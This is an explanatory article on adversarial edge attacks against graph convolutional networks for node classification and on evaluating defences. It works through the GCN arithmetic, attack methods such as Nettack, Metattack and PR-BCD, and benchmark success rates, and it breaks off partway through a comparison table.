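# Attacks on the graph in node classification with graph convolutional networks, and how to score a defence by the reduction in attack success

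## How a graph convolutional network classifies nodes, and how one edge can change the result

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of them. Scientific papers and the citations between them form a graph, as do the members of a social network and their friendships. In node classification, a program is given the classes of a few nodes, such as the topics of some papers, and predicts the classes of the rest. A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that does this by computing each node's output from its own features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the version that later papers on attacks used as their standard target.

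Using information from a node's neighbours raises accuracy a lot, but it also exposes the GCN to attack. Anyone who can add or remove a few edges near a node can change the information it receives and, quite often, the class that the GCN predicts for it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on GCNs. Defences followed quickly, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) counted 49 papers that proposed one.

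Comparing defences requires a common measure. *Can Adversarial Network Attack be Defended?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the average defence rate, the share of successful attacks that a defence prevents, relative to the same classifier without it. What counts as a successful attack, and how hard one is to achieve, depends on fairly simple arithmetic inside the GCN.

### Graphs, features and labels

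An $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges of a graph with $N$ nodes. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The graphs here are undirected, so $A_{ij} = A_{ji}$. A second matrix, $X$, holds the node features, one row per node.

Much of the research uses the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Their nodes are documents and their edges are citations, whose direction Kipf and Welling ignore. A document's features record which words it contains, but not their order. A fourth graph, Polblogs, links political blogs from around the 2004 US election and has two classes. It has no node features, as Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*. A GCN can still run on such a graph if each node is given a unique identifier as its feature.

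| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Mean degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 2.8 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | none | 27.4 |

The sizes of the citation networks come from Kipf and Welling, and the size of Polblogs comes from Zügner and colleagues. The degree of a node is the number of edges it has, so the mean degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. Similar dataset names can refer to graphs of different sizes. The "Cora ML" of Mujkanovic and colleagues has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, while the "Cora-ML" of Zügner and colleagues has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so anyone comparing results across papers should check the node counts first.

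Kipf and Welling train on only 20 labelled nodes per class, which is 140 of the 2,708 documents in Cora and 60 of the 19,717 in PubMed. Training is transductive, meaning that the GCN has access to every edge and the features of every node, including the nodes whose classes it will later predict.

Such a small number of labels can be enough because connected nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily. For example, a paper that cites three papers on neural networks is probably about neural networks too. In the graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues use, 80% of the edges in Cora ML and 74% in Citeseer join nodes of the same class. In other graphs, called heterophilous, connected nodes mostly differ in class.

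### The two-layer GCN

Kipf and Welling compute the predictions for all nodes at once, in two layers. The first layer produces a matrix of hidden values, $P$, and the second turns it into the predictions, $Z$:

$$P = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right)$$

$$Z = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\hat{A} P W^{(1)}\right)$$

The symbols, roughly in the order in which the calculation needs them:

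- $X$ is the feature matrix, with $N$ rows and one column for each of the $C$ features.
- $W^{(0)}$ is a $C \times H$ matrix of weights, which training adjusts. It turns the $C$ features of each node into $H$ hidden values, so $P$ has $N$ rows and $H$ columns.
- $\tilde{A} = A + I_N$ is the adjacency matrix plus the identity matrix $I_N$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives each node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that its own features count as well as those of its neighbours.
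- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of degrees, with $\tilde{D}_{ii} = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}$. These degrees include the self-loop, so a node with one neighbour has degree 2.
- $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. Its entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ divided by $\sqrt{\tilde{D}_{ii}\tilde{D}_{jj}}$. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces the values of each node with a weighted sum over the node itself and its neighbours. This is one propagation step.
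- $\operatorname{ReLU}$ sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- $W^{(1)}$ is a second matrix of trained weights, of size $H \times F$. It turns the hidden values into one score for each of the $F$ classes.
- $\operatorname{softmax}$ turns the $F$ scores of a node into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Row $v$ of $Z$ therefore holds the class probabilities of node $v$, and the GCN predicts the class with the highest one. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ by gradient descent, to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled nodes:

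$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in T} \ln Z_{i,y_i}$$

Here $T$ is the set of labelled nodes, and $y_i$ is the class of node $i$. The loss is small when the GCN gives high probability to the correct class. Chen and colleagues use the same network and loss, so their average defence rates are for this model.

For an attacker, the interesting part is $\hat{A}$. Written out for two connected nodes $u$ and $v$, with degrees $d_u$ and $d_v$ that include the self-loops, its entry is

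$$\hat{A}_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}$$

and the weight of a node on itself is $1/d_u$. Training has no influence on these numbers. The degrees alone fix how much each neighbour counts, so an attacker who knows the graph can work out the weight of a new edge before adding it.

The calculation multiplies by $\hat{A}$ twice, once in each layer. The first step brings in the features of direct neighbours and the second brings in what those neighbours have just collected, so a prediction depends on the nodes up to two edges away and on nothing beyond them. (Adding an edge can of course bring a far-off node within reach.)

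*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares GCNs with ordinary fully connected networks, which use only the node features. Adding the graph raises accuracy from 0.531 to 0.708 with one layer and from 0.559 to 0.798 with two. In net terms, the two-layer GCN classifies almost a quarter of the nodes correctly only because it uses their edges. An attacker who controls edges can try to remove all of that gain, and sometimes more.

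### What the attacker may do

A GCN classifies a node correctly when the true class has the highest score. The classification margin measures by how much. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, define it for a node $v$ with true class $y$ as

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the score that the model gives to class $c$. An attack on a correctly classified node succeeds when it pushes this margin below zero.

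Without some limit the attacker could simply rewrite the graph. The usual limit is a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of edges the attacker may add or remove:

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \leq \Delta$$

with $A'$ the adjacency matrix after the attack. Some papers write $2\Delta$ on the right-hand side, because they count changed matrix entries and each undirected edge occupies two of them. Zügner and colleagues add a second condition, that the distribution of degrees must stay statistically close to the original, so that the tampering is hard to notice. Mujkanovic and colleagues impose the budget and nothing else. Attackers can also change node features, but most papers on defences consider only edges.

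An attacker can change the graph before or after the classifier is trained. In an evasion attack the change comes after training, so the weights $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ stay fixed. In a poisoning attack it comes before training, and the GCN learns its weights from the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to plan because evaluating each candidate edit would in principle require retraining the GCN, but in practice the difference in difficulty can be small. When Zügner and colleagues chose edits using a simplified model and then retrained the real GCN on the altered graph, it still misclassified almost every target. They consider poisoning the more realistic case for transductive learning, where the nodes to be classified are already part of the training graph. Evasion fits a system that keeps its trained weights and applies them as the graph grows.

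A targeted attack is meant to change the classification of one chosen node, such as an account that a fraudster wants the system to classify as honest, while a global attack is meant to lower accuracy over the whole test set. In a targeted attack, the attacker may edit the target's own edges or may control only some other nodes and work through them. Zügner and colleagues call the first a direct attack and the second an influencer attack. Influencer attacks are much weaker. On Cora-ML, the GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly before any attack, 67% after an influencer attack through five nearby nodes, and 1% after a direct attack.

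Then there is the question of what the attacker knows. Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything: the trained weights, the graph, the features and the labels.
- In a gray-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights but has the training data and labels. This is enough to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the classifier under attack, and to compute the edits on that.
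- In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor labels, though they may see the graph and may be able to query the classifier for its outputs.

An attacker may also know only part of the graph. In one experiment, Zügner and colleagues gave their attack only the part nearest to the target. With 10% of the nodes visible, a direct attack still did serious damage, although it needed more edits than with the full graph. An influencer attack needed about 75% of the nodes to be visible. In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) designed a global attack that uses only the edges, without features, labels or information about the model.

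These choices affect any later score. Ngo and colleagues assume a gray-box attacker, while Mujkanovic and colleagues assume a stronger, white-box one, and a defence that withstands the first may well fail against the second.

### One edge, worked by hand

A small example shows why a single edge can be enough. Take two classes and let one number, a score, stand for everything the trained weights have extracted from a node's features. A positive score points to the correct class of the target and a negative score to the wrong one. Leave out the ReLU and allow one propagation step. The output of a node $u$ is then

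$$z_u = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{s_v}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}$$

where $s_v$ is the score of node $v$ and $\mathcal{N}(u)$ contains $u$ and its neighbours. All degrees include the self-loop.

The target has a score of 0.2 and one neighbour, so its degree is 2. The neighbour has a score of 0.4 and also has degree 2. The output is

$$\frac{0.2}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{2 \cdot 2}} = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30$$

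which is positive, so the classification is correct. Now the attacker adds one edge, from the target to a node with a score of −1 whose degree becomes 3. The degree of the target also becomes 3:

$$\frac{0.2}{3} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{3 \cdot 2}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{3 \cdot 3}} \approx 0.067 + 0.163 - 0.333 \approx -0.10$$

Adding the edge flips the target's predicted class. The new neighbour contributes −0.33, and the target's higher degree shrinks the existing total from 0.30 to 0.23. Most of the change comes from the new neighbour's contribution.

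If the added node is instead a hub, with the same score of −1 but a final degree of 100, its weight drops to $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.058, and the output stays positive at about 0.17. With these numbers, the attack works if the added node's final degree is 6 or less and fails if it is higher.

If the target instead has nine neighbours like the first one, its degree is 10 and the clean output is about 0.82. This is higher than any individual score because the weights in a row of $\hat{A}$ need not add up to one, and here they add up to about 2.1. Adding the same hostile edge, which raises the other node's degree to 3, lowers the output only to about 0.61.

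| Case | From the target itself | From its original neighbours | From the added node | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One neighbour, no attack | 0.100 | 0.200 | – | 0.30 |
| One neighbour, edge to a node of degree 3 | 0.067 | 0.163 | −0.333 | −0.10 |
| One neighbour, edge to a hub of degree 100 | 0.067 | 0.163 | −0.058 | 0.17 |
| Nine neighbours, no attack | 0.020 | 0.805 | – | 0.82 |
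| Nine neighbours, edge to a node of degree 3 | 0.018 | 0.768 | −0.174 | 0.61 |

If the new neighbour has degree 3, the attack succeeds only if that neighbour's score is below about −0.69. If the attacker instead removes the edge to the target's single neighbour, the target is left with only its own score and ends at 0.20, so it is still classified correctly. Deleting edges can only remove existing support, whereas an added edge can bring in a strong opposing signal from anywhere in the graph.

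### Why low degree makes a target fragile

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, give the general form of this arithmetic. For a one-layer GCN they define the noise that a new edge between $u$ and $v$ brings in as

$$\mathrm{LN}(u,v) = \frac{\mathrm{DIS}(u,v)}{\sqrt{(|\mathcal{N}_u|+1)(|\mathcal{N}_v|+1)}}$$

The numerator measures how much the model's outputs for the two nodes differ. The denominator contains their degrees, including self-loops, after the edge is added. A small denominator makes the noise large, so a low degree at either node helps the attacker. Fang and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting in which each node's features encode only its class and most neighbours share a class.

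Flipping the target with nine neighbours takes five added edges if each added node has a score of −1 and ends up with degree 3. Four leave the output at about 0.08, and the fifth takes it to about −0.07. The target with one neighbour needs only one added edge. In this example, the number of edges the attacker must add grows in proportion to the target's degree, at very roughly one for every two existing edges.

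Attacks on real graphs behave much the same way. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked individual nodes with degrees from 1 to 25 and found that the budget needed to misclassify a node is usually proportional to its degree. When they allowed as many edits as the target had edges, they misclassified the same fraction of nodes with degree 1 as of nodes with degree 5. Zügner and colleagues had already accounted for this by setting the budget to the target's degree plus two. Ngo and colleagues tested seven attacks with a small fixed budget and found that most high-degree nodes were still classified correctly.

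Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the common conjecture that global attacks mostly break low-degree nodes, but could not confirm it. Nodes of all degrees failed at about the same rate. The claim that low-degree nodes are fragile therefore applies to attackers who pick a target and can make a few edits to attack it.

### Which edges do the damage

The example also depends on the score of −1. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined the edits made by several attack methods and found that the most powerful was connecting the target to nodes with different features and labels. The methods also added edges more often than they removed them, and changing features alone generally did not change the predicted class.

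In one case, Wu and colleagues used Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, to attack node 200 of Cora-ML. The node had degree 3. Nettack was allowed to change both edges and features, but it changed only edges. It removed the edge to node 1582, a document that shared some words with node 200, and added edges to nodes 1762 and 350, which had no words in common with node 200. Several defences exploit this pattern by filtering out edges between dissimilar nodes.

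Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a global attack called Metattack. When it changed 5% of the edges, it added 226 and deleted 27 in Cora, and added 181 and deleted 2 in Citeseer. Most of the added edges joined nodes with different labels and very dissimilar features. Additions were a smaller share of the changes in Polblogs, where nodes have many more edges that can be deleted. With 25% of the edges changed there, Metattack added 2,500 and deleted 1,678.

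All of this assumes that the graph is homophilous. In a heterophilous graph, neighbours tend to belong to different classes, so an edge to a node of another class is not unusual. Fang and colleagues analyse only homophilous graphs because ordinary GCNs usually perform poorly on heterophilous ones, and they caution that their findings may not apply to heterophilous graphs.

The evidence on the degree of the added node is somewhat more mixed. Hussain and colleagues tested it directly by sorting the nodes of five graphs into ten groups by degree, adding random edges between each pair of groups (5% of the original number of edges each time), and training a GCN on the result. Accuracy fell most when the new edges joined low-degree nodes to each other. In a second experiment, they sorted nodes by their distance in the graph and found that edges between distant nodes did more harm than edges between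 close ones. That fits the point about dissimilarity, because nodes far apart tend to belong to different communities and so to different classes.

But the hub in the worked example is harmless partly because the example stops after one propagation step. With two steps, the target also receives what the hub has collected from its neighbours. Suppose the hub's 98 other neighbours all have a score of −1 and degree 2. After the first step, the hub's value is about −6.9, because it sums 98 small contributions of the same sign. After the second, the target's output is about −0.23 and its class has flipped. The node of degree 3 would bring the target's output only to about −0.14, assuming that node's one remaining neighbour also has a score of −1 and degree 2. If the hub's neighbours are instead evenly split between the classes, their contributions cancel and the target's output stays at about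 0.17.

So a hub is a poor choice for the attacker when its neighbourhood is mixed, but possibly an excellent one when its neighbours all belong to the wrong class. Hussain and colleagues' results with random edges suggest that low-degree nodes work better on average, but a careful attacker can look for nodes that do better than average. The best choice also depends on the classifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that edges to nodes of very high degree were particularly effective against one defence, which runs the GCN on a simplified (low-rank) version of the adjacency matrix.

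## Choosing and running an attack

An attacker who may change one edge anywhere in Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes to choose from. If every edit must involve the target node, there are 2,707 options for one edge and about $10^{15}$ combinations for five. No attacker can try all of these combinations, so every attack uses some shortcut to find harmful edits. Some shortcuts work much better than others on a given graph, and an evaluator who picks an unsuitable one can easily conclude that a vulnerable classifier is robust.

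### FGA: following the gradient

The group behind the average defence rate had published an attack a year earlier. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, turned the GCN's training method against it. The fast gradient attack (FGA) keeps the trained weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix instead, counting only the loss of the target node $t$:

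$$L_t = -\ln Z_{t,y_t}, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

A positive $g_{ij}$ means that adding an edge between $i$ and $j$ should raise the loss, and a negative one means that deleting the edge should. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute $g$ on the current graph, and average $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$ because the graph is undirected.
2. Discard the impossible edits, which would add an edge that already exists or delete one that doesn't.
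3. Flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

FGA has direct and indirect versions, and an unlimited one that may edit any edge. It is fast because one gradient computation covers every pair of nodes, but storing a value for every pair takes memory that grows with $N^2$. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) had described nearly the same method a few months earlier, under the name GradArgmax.

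FGA's weakness is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas an edge is either present or absent. The one-neighbour target from the worked example has an output of 0.30. The attacker can connect it to node $a$, which has a score of −0.55 and no edges yet, or to node $b$, which has a score of −0.75 and one edge. To get a gradient, the attacker lets the new edge's weight vary between 0 and 1 and takes the slope of the output at weight 0.

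| New neighbour | Its degree, before → after | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change | Output after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node $a$, score −0.55 | 1 → 2 | −0.489 | −0.295 | 0.005 |
| Node $b$, score −0.75 | 2 → 3 | −0.475 | −0.320 | −0.020 |

The gradient ranks node $a$ above node $b$, but only connecting the target to $b$ changes its class. A new edge raises the degree of the nodes at both ends, which reduces the edge's own weight. The gradient does not account for this reduction, and the error is larger for node $a$, whose degree doubles.

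### Nettack: computing the effect of each edge

Zügner and colleagues had already seen this problem on real data. When they plotted gradients against actual changes in the loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes even in sign. Their attack, Nettack, computes the actual change instead. Its objective is to find the altered graph that maximises

$$\max_{c \neq y_t} \ln Z_{t,c} - \ln Z_{t,y_t}$$

after the GCN has retrained on that graph. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, measured in log-probabilities.

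Retraining for every candidate edge would take far too long. Nettack therefore trains a surrogate model once, on the clean graph, and makes it simpler than the real GCN by leaving out the ReLU. The two weight matrices then merge into one:

$$Z = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right)$$

With $X$ and $W$ fixed, the target's class scores depend only on its row of $\hat{A}^2$. Flipping an edge changes this row, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry in constant time. Nettack can therefore compute the surrogate's exact new margin for every permitted flip. It makes the best one and repeats the process on the altered graph.

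An edit is permitted only if it passes a test on the distribution of degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a power law. Nettack fits one power law to the original degrees, one to the altered degrees and one to both sets combined, and compares their log-likelihoods $l$:

$$\Lambda = 2\left(l_{\text{original}} + l_{\text{altered}} - l_{\text{combined}}\right)$$

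A large $\Lambda$ means that two separate power laws fit much better than a shared one, which would reveal the attack. Nettack accepts an edit only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. This is much stricter than an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, which would allow values up to 3.84. The attack succeeded even under this limit.

The running time for edge edits grows with $\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot N \cdot h$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of nodes the attacker controls and $h$ is the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood. In a direct attack $|\mathcal{A}|$ is 1.

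In their 2018 experiments, Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a gradient attack adapted from image classification and with random edges to nodes of other classes. On Cora-ML, the GCN still classified 1% of targets correctly after Nettack, 3% after the gradient attack and 61% after the random attack. On Polblogs, the figures were 6%, 41% and 36%, so the gradient attack did less damage there than random edges did.

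### RL-S2V: learning from the classifier's predictions

Nettack needs the training data and labels, and FGA needs either those or the trained weights. Dai and colleagues designed RL-S2V for an attacker who has none of these but can query the classifier and see the classes it predicts. According to Jin and colleagues, RL-S2V was the first black-box attack on graphs to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

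Each attack is a sequence of $m$ edits. The state is the current graph together with the target, and an action adds or deletes one edge. The program receives a reward only after the last edit, which is 1 if the classifier misclassifies the target and −1 if it classifies it correctly. Over many attempts, the program learns a function $Q$ that estimates the final reward each action leads to. To attack, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

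Estimating $Q$ for every pair of nodes would again be too expensive, so Dai and colleagues split each action into two choices, one for each end of the edge:

$$Q_1(s, u) = \max_{v} Q_2(s, u, v)$$

The program picks $u$ using $Q_1$, then $v$ using $Q_2$. On a graph the size of Cora, this takes about 5,400 estimates per edit instead of more than 7 million. A small graph neural network called structure2vec (the "S2V" in the name) computes the estimates from the nodes' features and surroundings, so what it learns on some targets can carry over to others, including ones the attacker can't query.

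The main drawback of RL-S2V is that training requires many queries. The method is also narrower than its description suggests, because its experiments on node classification only deleted edges, as Zügner and colleagues point out. In the worked example, deleting edges could never change the target's predicted class. A later method, ReWatt, outperformed RL-S2V. According to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), ReWatt's designers credit this partly to a better balance of additions and deletions.

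### Metattack: taking gradients through training

The attacks so far aim at one node. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced the first global poisoning attack on node classification, now usually known as Metattack. It looks for the altered graph $A'$ that does the most harm to a model trained on it:

$$\max_{A'} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*, A') \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, A')$$

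Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Ideally $L_{\text{attack}}$ would be the loss on the test nodes, but the attacker doesn't know their labels. Zügner and Günnemann offer two substitutes. One is the loss on the training nodes, since a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly on other nodes too. The other is the loss measured against guesses of the missing labels, which the attacker gets by training a model.

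FGA treats the weights as fixed, but in a poisoning attack they depend on the graph. Suppose training consists of $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta_s, A)$$

Every $\theta_s$ after the first depends on $A$, both directly and through the earlier steps. Metattack backpropagates through these steps to the initial weights to compute the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the loss after training with respect to each entry of $A$. It flips the pair with the most promising meta-gradient, provided that the edit passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without edges. It then retrains the surrogate on the new graph and repeats the process.

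This takes a lot of computation. In the 5% example from Jin and colleagues, Metattack made 253 changes to Cora, which would take 253 training runs, and computing each meta-gradient means keeping the intermediate steps of the run in memory. Zügner and Günnemann also describe approximations that need less computation. The simplest ignores the effect of the graph on the weights, so it uses the same kind of gradient as FGA. With the full method, Zügner and Günnemann could make a GCN less accurate than a model that ignores the edges.

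### PGD and PR-BCD: spreading the budget over many pairs

Nettack and Metattack commit to one edit at a time and never take it back. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) applied to graphs, chooses all the edits together. It gives each pair of nodes a number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the attacker will flip that pair. It then repeats two operations:

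- Move all the $p_{ij}$ a small step in the direction that raises the attacker's loss.
- Project them back into the permitted range, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most $\Delta$.

At the end, the attacker draws a set of edits at random with these probabilities. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes drawing several sets and keeping the one that does the most damage. The budget holds only on average, so a set can contain more than $\Delta$ edits. The evaluator should reject any set that exceeds this limit.

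Like FGA, PGD has to store a number for every pair of nodes. This is manageable for Cora but not for OGB-arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 computer science papers with more than 14 billion pairs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of pairs at a time. After each step it keeps the promising pairs and replaces the others with new random ones, so its memory use depends on the size of the block, not on $N^2$. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), this has allowed attacks on graphs with up to 100 million nodes.

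Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PR-BCD on OGB-arXiv with blocks of 1 million pairs for 200 steps, then continued for 50 more with the best block. Even if every block had been entirely new, the attack would have considered only about 1.4% of the possible pairs. This can be enough because a large graph has many harmful edits and the attacker needs to find only some of them. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* found that PR-BCD did about as well on small graphs as the version that considers every pair. Block size mattered more on large graphs, so an evaluator should check whether a larger block makes the attack stronger.

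PGD and PR-BCD can be targeted or global, depending on the loss. They can attack any classifier that provides gradients, including a defended one, so they are a natural basis for adaptive attacks.

### SGA and GOttack: cutting down the candidates

A two-layer GCN classifies the target using only nodes within two edges of it, so most of a large graph is irrelevant to a targeted attack. SGA, from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), extracts a small subgraph around the target and uses gradients only within it.

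SGA deals with a second weakness of gradient attacks. With two classes, the gradient of $-\ln Z_{t,y_t}$ is proportional to $1 - Z_{t,y_t}$, so it almost vanishes when the surrogate is nearly certain of the correct class. Rounding errors can then hide the differences between candidate edges. SGA introduces a scale factor that makes the surrogate less confident, which keeps the gradients usable.

GOttack (2025) also narrows the search. It groups nodes by their orbits, meaning the positions they occupy in small patterns of edges, such as the middle or the end of a path. It considers only edges to nodes in the groups that make better attack partners and, like Nettack, ranks those edges by the surrogate's loss. Four of the researchers who wrote the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues had earlier developed GOttack, which does not rank first in that benchmark.

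### L1D-RND: a simple baseline

Ngo and colleagues added a much simpler attack of their own, L1D-RND, which needs no surrogate, labels or gradients. For each edit it tosses a coin:

- Heads, it takes a random sample of the nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target, and connects the target to the one with the highest degree.
- Tails, it takes a random sample of the target's original neighbours, and deletes the edge to the one with the largest influence score. This score is the sum of the absolute feature values of the neighbour and all the nodes around it.

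L1D-RND did better than entirely random edits in 84% of the settings where Ngo and colleagues compared the two. Connecting to hubs is still not an obvious choice, because a hub with mixed neighbours did little harm in the worked example.

### How the attacks do on undefended models

Ngo and colleagues tested L1D-RND and six of the published attacks, leaving out RL-S2V and Metattack. They ran the published attacks as transfer attacks, computing each one on a surrogate (a plain GCN for all but SGA) and then applying it to the classifier under test. All targets were correctly classified beforehand, so the results are attack success rates, meaning the share of these targets that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. The table gives the rates, in percent, for evasion attacks with a budget of one edge on an undefended GCN. Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages.

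| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |

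These success rates are far below Nettack's near-total success in 2018, largely because the budget in 2018 was the target's degree plus two. With a budget of five edges on Cora, Nettack's success rate rises from 29.6% to 63.7%. Ngo and colleagues also included more high-degree targets.

The published attacks have success rates on Cora that are too close to rank. The rates span about 6 percentage points, and each has a standard deviation of 3.5 to 5.2 points across runs. The differences are clearer with larger budgets and other classifiers. PR-BCD was the strongest attack on the GCN at every budget on Cora and Citeseer, but not when the classifier differed from its surrogate. With five edges on Cora, PR-BCD reached 51.1% against GraphSAGE, a network that combines neighbours differently, while Nettack reached 63.7%. This matters for testing defences because a defended classifier usually differs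 from a plain GCN too.

Attacks generally succeeded more often when the model was retrained on the altered graph (poisoning) than when it was not (evasion). With one edge changed, Nettack's average success rate over the three homophilous graphs and four undefended models was 32.5% for poisoning and 27.8% for evasion.

On the heterophilous graphs, however, Nettack came last of the seven attacks at every budget in nine of the ten combinations of graph, classifier and attack timing. On Squirrel, it flipped no more than 2.1% of the targets even with five edges. The GCN is vulnerable there, since one edge chosen by FGA flips 62.4% of the targets. Ngo and colleagues do not isolate the reason for Nettack's failure. Its linear surrogate is an obvious possible cause, but SGA also uses one and reaches 52.0%, so I would not attribute the failure to that alone. The degree test is another possible cause.

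Running times differ even more than success rates do. The next table gives them in seconds for a budget of one edge. The OGB-arXiv column excludes the time spent training the surrogate.

| Attack | Cora, 50 targets | PubMed, 50 targets | OGB-arXiv, one target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGA | 0.4 | 14 | out of memory |
| Nettack | 20 | 424 | 1,256 |
| PGD | 111 | 4,115 | out of memory |
| PR-BCD | 159 | 174 | 13 |
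| SGA | 17 | 18 | 0.5 |
| GOttack | 8 | 154 | 615 |
| L1D-RND | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

PubMed has about seven times as many nodes as Cora. SGA and PR-BCD take hardly any longer on PubMed than on Cora, but Nettack takes about 20 times as long and PGD nearly 40 times. On OGB-arXiv, FGA would need more than 100 GiB of memory, and Nettack takes about 21 minutes per target, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets with one edge each. Ngo and colleagues capped computing time at 120 hours, and only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND could complete the full set of tests on OGB-arXiv. SGA was the strongest of the three. Against the GCN, its success rate rose from 36.7% with one edge to 58.7% with five, while PR-BCD went from 23.3% to 39.3% and L1D-RND from 16.0% to 36.7%.

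### Why every test needs a simple baseline

An evaluator who tested the GCN on Squirrel with Nettack alone would have seen the attack fail on about 98% of the targets, and the GCN would have looked very robust. Running L1D-RND as well would have revealed the mistake in seconds, because it picks edges almost at random and still succeeded 13 times as often. When an optimised attack does worse than a near-random one, something is wrong with the attack, and its results are weak evidence of the classifier's robustness.

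An attack that rarely succeeds also makes any measurement of a defence unreliable. Nettack's success rate on Squirrel works out to 14 successes in 750 attempts. A defence that happened to prevent seven of those successes would be credited with halving them, even if it did nothing against FGA.

The baseline is also useful when the optimised attack works. On Cora, one edge chosen by Nettack succeeds 29.6% of the time and one chosen by L1D-RND 13.2%, so a bit more than half of Nettack's success comes from choosing the edge well. The gap widens with the budget, since L1D-RND levels off at about 33%. But with one edge on Cora, L1D-RND beat every published attack when the classifier was PNA, a network that combines neighbours in several ways at once. On OGB-arXiv it beat PR-BCD in eight of ten tests against GraphSAGE. It is also the strongest of the seven attacks against some defences, possibly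 because those defences screen for the kinds of edges that optimised attacks tend to choose.

L1D-RND is only a minimum test, though. Its result with one edge on Squirrel has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so it needs many runs. A classifier that withstands it may still be easily fooled by a better attack.

### Matching the attack to the test

| Attack | Type | How it chooses edits | Main cost | Suitable for |
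| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGA | targeted | largest gradient | a value for every pair of nodes | quick tests on small graphs, including heterophilous ones |
| Nettack | targeted | exact effect on a linear surrogate | scoring every permitted edge | small homophilous graphs |
| RL-S2V | targeted | learned estimate of the final reward | many queries | systems that reveal only their predictions |
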